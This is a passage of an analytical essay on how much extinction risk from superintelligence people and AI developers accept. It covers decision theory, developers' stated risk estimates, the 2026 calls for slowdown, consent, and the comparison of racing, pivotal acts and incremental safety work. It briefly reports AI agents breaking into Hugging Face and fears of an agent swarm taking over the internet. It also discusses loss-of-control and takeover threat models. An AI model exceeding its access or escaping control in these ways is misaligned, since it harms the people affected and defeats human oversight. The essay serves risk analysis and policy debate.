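Other readers questioned the alternative to launching, since better medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. If it raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the patient planner in the 10 percent case would wait until the risk was about 4 percent, which would take 24 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify longer delays, and he modelled sharp falls in mortality, but he did not estimate how likely they are. He thinks progress against ageing has been slow so far. His 97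 percent limit applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it gives little guidance to anyone who could launch later or fund ageing research in the meantime.

Some outcomes may also be worse than death. One reader feared that a few powerful people would align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life is as bad as the good one is good and lasts as long, each percentage point of its probability lowers the acceptable chance of extinction by two points. A 10 percent chance would lower the limit from 97 to 77 percent. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. The economics papers have mostly avoided the question. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that Jones's work assumes a misaligned system would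 harm people.

Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose a project would certainly kill a random 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the project would be worth doing by his rule, but most people would be horrified by it. Jones makes the same assumption, though he grants that many people see a 10 percent chance of extinction differently from the certain death of 10 percent of people, and he thinks this could lead to more caution. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models both the risk of dying individually and the risk that everyone dies. As its subtitle suggests, acknowledging the risk of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it, since people who expect extinction have more reason to consume now.

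Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly run pause could drive development underground or into the military, let computing power build up for a sudden leap later, or become a permanent ban. He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, since it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months long.

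### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones turns from how much risk to accept to how much to spend on reducing it. He again starts from the value of life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the money reduces it. In most of his scenarios, the justified spending is at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight given to future generations. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

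Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion for nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, while the longtermist case would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices that no democracy would impose. So people who count only existing lives disagree with longtermists about how long to delay AI, but both have reason to want much more spending on safety.

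*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) examines how much time that money could buy. Gan imagines a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. He adopts the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that an 18-month dash to AI that outclasses top human experts has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The final system's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and together they take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

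His preferred policy is to do safety research first and then repeat the original development schedule. Customers lose less from the delay than it might seem, because computing power keeps growing during the wait. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which this policy fulfills both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. At the productivity he fitted to the AI Futures Project's figures, the version with the smallest loss spends 7.5 months learning, and the loss is 4.1 percent.

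Gan does not convert between lives and services, so he avoids the choice of utility function that drives Jones's results. He can say what would have to be given up to reach 8 percent, but not whether 8 percent is acceptable. Delay also fails to reduce some of the risk. Part of the risk comes from each month that a powerful system is running, and slowing down adds such months. Another part comes from each step to a stronger system, and taking those steps more slowly reduces this risk only if safety research improves in the meantime. Nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces this risk.

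## What AI developers and accelerationists have said they would accept

AI companies are scaling up their systems without that measurement, although several of their leaders have estimated the chance of disaster. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk of AI going wrong (Fortune, 2023). At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really, really well. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, and his estimate may include disasters that leave survivors.

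Others have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists up to 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He was defending Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger and Coxon share the fear, but only Coxon resigned, so a forecast of disaster doesn't show what chance of it the forecaster would accept.

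### When someone thinks the benefits are worth it

Few people have put a number on the risk to civilization they would accept in exchange for large enough benefits, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so in 2023. He proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would tolerate, and set his own at 2 percent because many other things threaten to wipe out humanity and AI might save us from them (Häggström, 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*).

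The table compares such figures with Cowen's game. For each risk, it shows how many times better a successful AI future must be than a world without AI to justify taking that risk, if failure is worth nothing.

| Chance of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Risk-neutral about total welfare | Squares probabilities, or takes the square root of total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Aaronson's limit | 1.02 | 1.04 |
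| 10% | Hubinger's minimum for the next decade | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 25% | Amodei's 2025 estimate, if "badly" means extinction | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 49% | Cowen's game | 1.96 | 3.84 |

Both of the cautious planners who refused Cowen's game would take a 25 percent risk for a future twice as good. So someone who believes Amodei's figure could build AI without sharing Bankman-Fried's view of risk. But she would have to think that not building it would leave the world roughly as it is. If she could get the same future at lower risk by building it a few years later, the comparison would change.

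Aaronson's limit is very cautious by this standard. A planner who maximized expected total welfare and refused any extinction risk above 2 percent would have to believe that successful AI would make the future only about 2 percent better. Anyone who expects a larger gain and still stops at 2 percent is giving extinction extra weight.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He declines to name his own limit but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

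Musk's best-known remark on the subject is harder to classify. After his company released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." He was expressing a wish about his own life and assuming that the technology is coming anyway. He did not say that the benefits would make up for everyone else's deaths.

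### If someone else would build it anyway

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the worst case "lights out for all of us". In 2019 he had said that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project. If that is right, a company doesn't remove the risk by abstaining. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read Amodei as saying flatly, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, that others will go ahead regardless.

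This argument can justify building AI without accepting any gamble. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careful company stays out and 25 percent if it joins. Even the most cautious planner should then want it to join, because joining makes the same good outcome more likely. But if its entry makes rivals hurry and raises the risk to 35 percent, the same reasoning implies that it should stay out.

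Each company is tempted to think it is the careful one. Häggström describes how DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, how distrust of DeepMind helped to inspire OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. These companies can't all have made the race safer by being more responsible than the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

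One way to tell whether someone relies on this argument is to ask what they would do if everyone could stop. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that building it safely is possible. Only the reason about authoritarian states depends on what others do. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

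He also rejects the comparison with gambling, saying that people wrongly imagine AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, when careful developers can make the risk very small. This is a fair objection to treating AI as Cowen's game, where the player can't change the odds. It is compatible with Amodei's 25 percent, which may describe what people will probably do rather than what they could do. But some risk remains after every precaution, and someone has to decide whether it is low enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

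### If human extinction would be no loss

Häggström uses the term "AI successionists" for people who favour the replacement of humanity by AI. They disagree with everyone else about the value of the losing outcome. If the AIs that replaced us were worth as much as today's world, a player in Cowen's game would end up with either one Earth's worth of value or two, and even the most cautious player would have no reason to refuse. If they were worth half as much, the risk-neutral planner would value the game at about 1.27 Earths instead of 1.02, but the planner who squares probabilities would still refuse, because she would value it at 0.89, less than the one Earth she already has.

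Successionists can appeal to total welfare, which need not be human welfare. They then need to show that our AI successors would have good lives, but nobody knows whether AI systems have any welfare at all. Successionism also can't explain why Amodei, Altman and Hubinger go ahead with developing AI, since all three describe extinction as the disaster to avoid.

Rejecting succession may not be enough to prevent it. In December 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that many people had said they opposed handing the future over to AI, and he praised an OpenAI post on the question. He also warned that once superintelligence exists, strong forces will push towards a handover, and that every known alternative looks worse in some way.

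### How positions moved in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed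 the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

By September some of them were asking for a slowdown as well as tools. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress because AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed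 first placing outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the responses. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, though he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right. The investor David Sacks replied that companies that feared superintelligence could simply agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulation first would look like blackmail. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued the week before that AI companies emphasized security dangers because they planned to sell security products.

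Sacks's challenge has some force, since the companies kept developing AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that Amodei denied any incident had caused it, and that smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

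He also asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to improve the next one, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Under their plan, a developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

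Both proposals accept some delay in exchange for better odds, and a risk-neutral planner could support that as readily as a cautious one. The change since 2025 is mostly in what developers think extra time can achieve, so it is weak evidence of their attitude to risk. Neither company has given up on building superintelligence. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example still draws others into the race to build it, and that even Anthropic's best safety practices are woefully inadequate.

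### What the public has been asked

Axios compares a 10 percent chance of extinction to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would tolerate that risk from an aeroplane, a drug or a reactor. Axios adds that the same figure, when used inside a laboratory, can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology.

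Polls show that the public is uneasy about AI, but not how much risk it would accept. About half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Someone who says that might accept a 1 percent chance of extinction for a cure for cancer, or might accept no risk at all. Häggström cites polls that suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. Those polls are closer to the question, but they still don't give a percentage to compare with Aaronson's 2 percent. Pollsters would have to tell people what they stood to gain, what would happen without AI and how likely each outcome was, as Cowen did for Bankman-Fried. Even then the answers might be unstable, since people reason poorly about small probabilities.

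### Who agreed to the risk

Häggström's 2025 paper opens by imagining you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead starts to open, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks the case against releasing a dangerous AI is stronger, because nobody knows the odds, everyone on Earth would be at risk, and the developers, unlike the driver, haven't asked.

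Small groups have made such decisions before. During the Manhattan Project, physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The first test went ahead in July 1945.

Häggström asks for collective rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse. If everyone could block large engineering projects in the same way, hardly any could proceed. A weaker rule would not be informed consent, because some people could not opt out. In 2026 he suggested that the consent of a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum.

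Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that everyone imposes risks on others without asking, for example by driving or by catching an illness they might pass on. He argues that risking other people's lives can't be wrong in itself, so the dispute must be about the numbers. This defeats an absolute veto, but Häggström had already rejected one, and he accepts that crossing a street carries a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Drivers also follow laws that the people they endanger can vote to change, which is roughly the kind of consent Häggström wants for AI.

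A more serious reply is that waiting also kills people who haven't consented. Bostrom, who compared building superintelligence to risky surgery, writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". A rule against exposing anyone to death without their consent would then forbid both launching superintelligence and delaying it. One can answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That distinction matters to many people, but it is hard to rely on it alone when delay may cause millions of deaths.

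Suppose one passenger in the taxi case is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. Jumping may then be the right choice, and the passengers may well want it, but the driver should still ask them if there is time. Bostrom's comparison supports this, because a surgeon who can ask the patient must do so, even when the patient will die without the operation. The harm from delay is a reason for voters to say yes, but it doesn't give a company the right to answer for them.

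Asking takes time, however. At today's death rate, about 62 million people, or 0.8 percent of those now alive, would die during a year's delay. If a successful launch would have saved them all, the delay would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for existing people. Amodei expects a much larger reduction from a year or two of safety research. The calculation assumes that nobody else launches in the meantime.

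A majority could still impose a deadly wait on the old and sick, or a deadly launch on people who would rather have waited, and future generations can't vote. But far fewer people make the decision now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, compared the proposed coordination to a cartel. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. Häggström goes further and wants people to decide whether companies should build superintelligence at all.

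## How risk attitude changes the ranking of racing, pivotal acts and incremental strategies

Most of the argument about superintelligence is over three strategies. Racing means trying to build advanced AI before rivals do. A pivotal act is a single drastic step, usually taken with powerful AI, meant to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Incremental work covers safety research, regulation and negotiated slowdowns, which improve the odds a little at a time. All three are gambles, so attitudes to risk affect which one a person prefers. But people who favour different strategies also tend to disagree about the odds, and that disagreement often decides their preference before risk attitude makes a difference.

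### Why careful people might race

The usual reason for racing is that someone worse will otherwise get there first, as when Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI before democracies do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every competitor thinks this way. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster.

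Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

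se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, they choose full safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and two others, with μ set to 2, so the best team's advantage can be up to twice what any team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
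| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Each figure is the chance of disaster. Teams that know their own or their rivals' capabilities make disaster more likely because they can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to stand a chance, and a leader who can see a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. The winner of a large field is then likely to be strong enough that it didn't need to skip precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, building trust between them and steering research towards methods where skipping precautions gains little.

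These teams maximize expected utility and have no taste for gambling, and they would all choose full safety if enmity were zero. Risk aversion can still make the race safer. Suppose a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, and the team's utility is the square root of value. The rival's success then has a utility of 0.71, so the team behaves as if its enmity were 0.29 instead of 0.5. With five such teams that each know only their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 44 to 23 percent. But if each team sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster, risk aversion changes nothing, because the team already counts coming second as a total loss.

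### The case for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that restraint by the leading developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) only delays the danger. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022) argues that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the leader holds back, or builds only a weak and safe system, somebody else will build the dangerous one. Yudkowsky concludes that the first developers with a powerful enough AI must use it to stop everyone else from building one that could destroy the world.

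Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the job would take. He thinks no weak, safe act would be enough, because an AI that could stop every other project could also kill everyone if its makers had got its aims wrong. He would still accept an AI that could carry out such a task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This doesn't show that he would want to play Cowen's double-or-nothing game. He thinks everyone will almost certainly die on the present course, and a person who hated risk could make the same choice if she believed that.

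The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that AI could cause extinction and that an unsafe project will probably follow a safe one if the world allows it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch 2022), he denies that the safe project must therefore attack the others. He argues that before a company has an AI capable of such an attack, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

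He also argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone attempts one. A company that plans to sabotage its competitors' computers, or to threaten them until they shut down, has to hire people who will tolerate such methods. Partners will distrust it, and its staff will suspect each other of disloyalty. If it gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to act before somebody stops it. Rivals will hear of the plan from people who leave, and will hurry because they fear for their property and physical safety. In the race model, this amounts to raising enmity (e). For five teams that know only their own capability, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 44 to 67 percent.

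Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI companies planning this. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes that many states and companies each build part of the defence, so that no single actor changes the world in one step. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting "world global dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vagueness makes Critch's version sound milder than it is.

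Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work among institutions doesn't remove the coercion, but it does give more people the chance to refuse, which is a real protection if the plan is bad. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* probably identified the main disagreement. People who defend pivotal acts have considered regulation, but they are much more pessimistic about convincing governments and don't regard "Humanity should do X" as a plan.

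### The same rules with different odds

The table illustrates these disagreements with invented numbers. A great future is worth 100, a middling one 40 and extinction 0. The moderate compares racing with incremental work, and the pessimist compares a pivotal act with incremental work.

| | Moderate: racing | Moderate: incremental | Pessimist: pivotal act | Pessimist: incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
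| Great future (100) | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Middling future (40) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 8% |
| Extinction (0) | 50% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected value | 50 | 44 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Expected square root of value | 5.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Value with squared probabilities | 25 | 28 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With the moderate's numbers, the choice depends on the planner's attitude to risk. A planner who is risk-neutral about value races and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction instead of 20 percent. The square-root planner and the planner who squares probabilities both choose incremental work.

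A planner who cares about the difference she makes would compare racing with what incremental work would have achieved. If the two results are independent, racing does worse than incremental work 40 percent of the time and better 40 percent of the time. The gains add 28 points to the average and the losses subtract 22, so she refuses to race if she weighs harm more than about 1.3 times as heavily as good. Independence is a doubtful assumption, because both strategies would go better if making AI safe turned out to be easy. If they always did well or badly together, the threshold would be 1.5.

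Small changes in the odds matter as much as these differences in attitude. Suppose the odds for racing stay fixed and, if incremental work avoids extinction, a middling future is three times as likely as a great one. The risk-neutral planner then switches to racing when the chance of extinction under incremental work passes 9 percent. The threshold is 24 percent for the planner who squares probabilities and 31 percent for the square-root planner. All three would therefore choose incremental work if they put that chance at 5 percent, and racing if they put it at 40 percent.

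With the pessimist's numbers, the pivotal act ranks first under all three rules because it stochastically dominates incremental work. Both have a 10 percent chance of avoiding extinction, and the pivotal act has a better chance of a great future. Only a cautious difference-maker would still refuse it, if the results are independent and she weighs harm more than about twice as heavily as good. She would do so for the same reason that she chose the worse prospect in an earlier example.

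Someone who proposes a drastic strategy may be no more willing to take risks than her critics, and may simply think the alternative is hopeless. One of Critch's readers suspected that most proponents of a pivotal act would agree it will probably fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work.

But pessimism about governments and pessimism about the technology have different effects. If governments can't cooperate, only incremental work suffers. If it is extremely hard to make a powerful AI safe, racing and pivotal acts suffer at least as much, because both depend on getting such an AI to work. Yudkowsky believes both things, and his recommendations have followed the second more closely since 2022. MIRI later said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call on governments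 to prohibit advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure it needs, according to Bostrom.

That adds an option to the pessimist's table. Suppose a treaty either holds and leads to a middling future, or fails and ends in extinction. The risk-neutral planner prefers it to the pivotal act if it has at least a 25 percent chance of holding, while both cautious planners need only 16 percent. Their attitude to risk therefore matters again once there is a credible safe alternative.

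Bostrom also says that the baseline is unsafe, but he is thinking mainly of disease and old age. He therefore recommends moving quickly and pausing only near the end, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban. Both arguments justify a risky course by pointing to a worse alternative, but they lead in opposite directions because the three writers disagree about which course is fatal.

### Futures worse than extinction

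The comparison changes again if some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew imagines one in which most people live in constant pain, perhaps enslaved to a small oligarchy. We can score such a lasting dystopia at −100, as bad as the great future is good.

A pivotal act is an obvious route to dystopia, since whoever can shut down every other AI project can probably overrule everyone in other ways too. If we move some of the pessimist's 90 percent chance of extinction under the pivotal act to dystopia, the risk-neutral planner still prefers the act until the chance of dystopia reaches 4.8 percent. The planner who squares probabilities gives it up at 0.3 percent, because the act no longer dominates and she won't accept a slightly higher chance of the worst result in exchange for a much higher chance of the best one.

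Plans that put survival first can fail the same test. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause would require a strong control apparatus, which might push the world towards totalitarianism. Suppose a strict worldwide ban would reduce the pessimist's chance of extinction from 90 to 60 percent, leave a 2 percent chance of a great future, raise the chance of a middling one to 33 percent and bring a 5 percent chance of dystopia. The risk-neutral planner supports the ban because its expected value is 10.2, compared with 5.2 for incremental work. The planner who squares probabilities rejects it because she scores it at −4.8, compared with 0.4 for incremental work. She would accept the ban only if the chance of dystopia were below about 2.6 percent.

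So a planner who is cautious about how the world turns out may not choose the strategy with the lowest chance of extinction, and may even race. Under incremental work, for example, an authoritarian state might win the race and impose a lasting dystopia. If dystopia replaces 5 of the 20 percentage points of extinction risk in the moderate's numbers, the planner who squares probabilities scores incremental work at about 18 and racing at 25, so she races. She would do so at any chance of dystopia above about 1.5 percent, provided that racing itself carried none.

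That proviso is hard to believe, and the results depend heavily on which strategy is assumed to carry the risk of a very bad outcome. If the pessimist thought that incremental work also had a 5 percent chance of ending in dystopia, the ban would be better under every rule. Nobody has good evidence for figures as precise as 0.3 or 1.5 percent. If a cautious planner uses them to choose between strategies, her choice mostly reflects which people she fears having power.

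### Doubting the pessimist

A little doubt can undo the dominance argument for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent. Suppose this pessimist gives a 10 percent chance that the moderate is right about incremental work. Incremental work then has a 3.8 percent chance of leading to a great future, a 13.2 percent chance of a middling one and an 83 percent chance of extinction. If the pivotal act still has a 10 percent chance of success, the risk-neutral planner narrowly prefers it, by 10 to 9.1. The square-root planner now prefers incremental work, by 1.2 to 1.0, and so does the planner who squares probabilities.

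The ranking depends on what she doubts. If she might be wrong about governments, incremental work looks better but the pivotal act doesn't. If she might be wrong about how hard it is to make AI safe, the pivotal act looks better too. If the pivotal act had a 50 percent chance of success in the world where she is wrong, its overall chance would be 14 percent, and all three planners would choose it again.

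Yudkowsky warned against reckless long shots in April 2022, two months before he set out the case for a pivotal act. He argued that people who face almost certain disaster tend to assume something improbable that would let their plan work, on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise, and do so again when they meet another unwelcome fact. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each 30 percent likely, is planning for a world that has a 2.7 percent chance of being real. He also thought that a plan in such an untested field that seems at first to have a 40 percent chance of working will in practice have none, and that desperate schemes usually do harm and divert people from sounder work.

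The warning applies to his own example. If the pivotal act's real chance is 5 percent instead of 10, and the pessimist's other numbers stay the same, incremental work ranks first under all three rules in the table. He might reply that incremental plans deserve the same discount, and many do. But a failed safety project usually leaves time for another attempt, while a failed pivotal act may itself be the disaster.

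*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish 2022) compares facing long odds to losing a game of Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that could still save a losing player, and good players choose moves that will win if it turns up. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a less depressing name, and added that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. One reader objected that card players know what is in the deck, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe don't know all their outs and may ruin several they haven't noticed by pursuing one they have.

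The same reader pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people drawn to drastic plans could outweigh many drawn to good ones. Ladish answered that people inclined to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That is only slightly reassuring, since the cult still killed people, and an advanced AI would make up for much of such a group's incompetence.

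### When rivals reason the same way

Each column of the table uses fixed odds for its strategy, but those odds depend on what others do. If one company concludes that racing is worth it, its competitors can make the same calculation. Racing has the higher expected value for the moderate only if its chance of success is above 44 percent. In the race model with high enmity and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 67 percent. A much smaller increase would remove the moderate's reason to race, even if she were risk-neutral.

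Pivotal acts have a related problem. Suppose five companies each have an AI that is too dangerous to use, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. In this example, only a company that has made the mistake acts, so a developer whose own tests look good enough should ask why rivals with similar systems are still waiting. This supports Critch's view that the decision should belong to an institution that several parties can check. Sharing test results would also help, though the race model suggests that sharing information about capability could make the companies hurry.

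### The value of waiting

The table also assumes that people must choose now. Suppose the moderate's even odds for racing are the average of two equally likely cases. If making AI safe is easy, racing has a 90 percent chance of success, and if it is hard, the chance is 10 percent. Incremental work has the same odds in both cases. A year of research would show which case is true.

If she waits, she can race in the easy case and choose incremental work in the hard one. Her overall odds are 55 percent for a great future, 30 percent for a middling one and 15 percent for extinction. Waiting dominates both racing now and committing to incremental work now, so all three planners wait. Waiting has an expected value of 67, compared with 50 for racing now. A risk-neutral planner would still wait if the delay carried up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything.

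Patience dominates here, so every rule favors it, just as every rule favored the drastic act with the pessimist's numbers. Extinction removes all later choices, and a successful pivotal act might too, if it left one group in permanent control. A slowdown usually leaves the other strategies available. But the argument for patience assumes that the research tells the two cases apart and that no rival launches first.

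It also assumes that the people who wait will act on what they learn, which Bostrom doubts. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A pause may also never end, because those in charge may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Even if everyone is consistent, the decision may always fall to people who are neither very old nor very ill and would personally gain from waiting a few more decades. By the time they grow old, younger people may have replaced them.

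He favours a pause by a leading developer, which requires a lead and can't go on forever. An international ban without good enforcement would leave AI to the least cooperative states. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, he suggests that the two sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Such an agreement would keep most of the value of waiting, whatever a planner's attitude to risk. But if the research showed that making AI safe was hard, it would protect planners less than a ban, because they would have to negotiate again before the period ran out.
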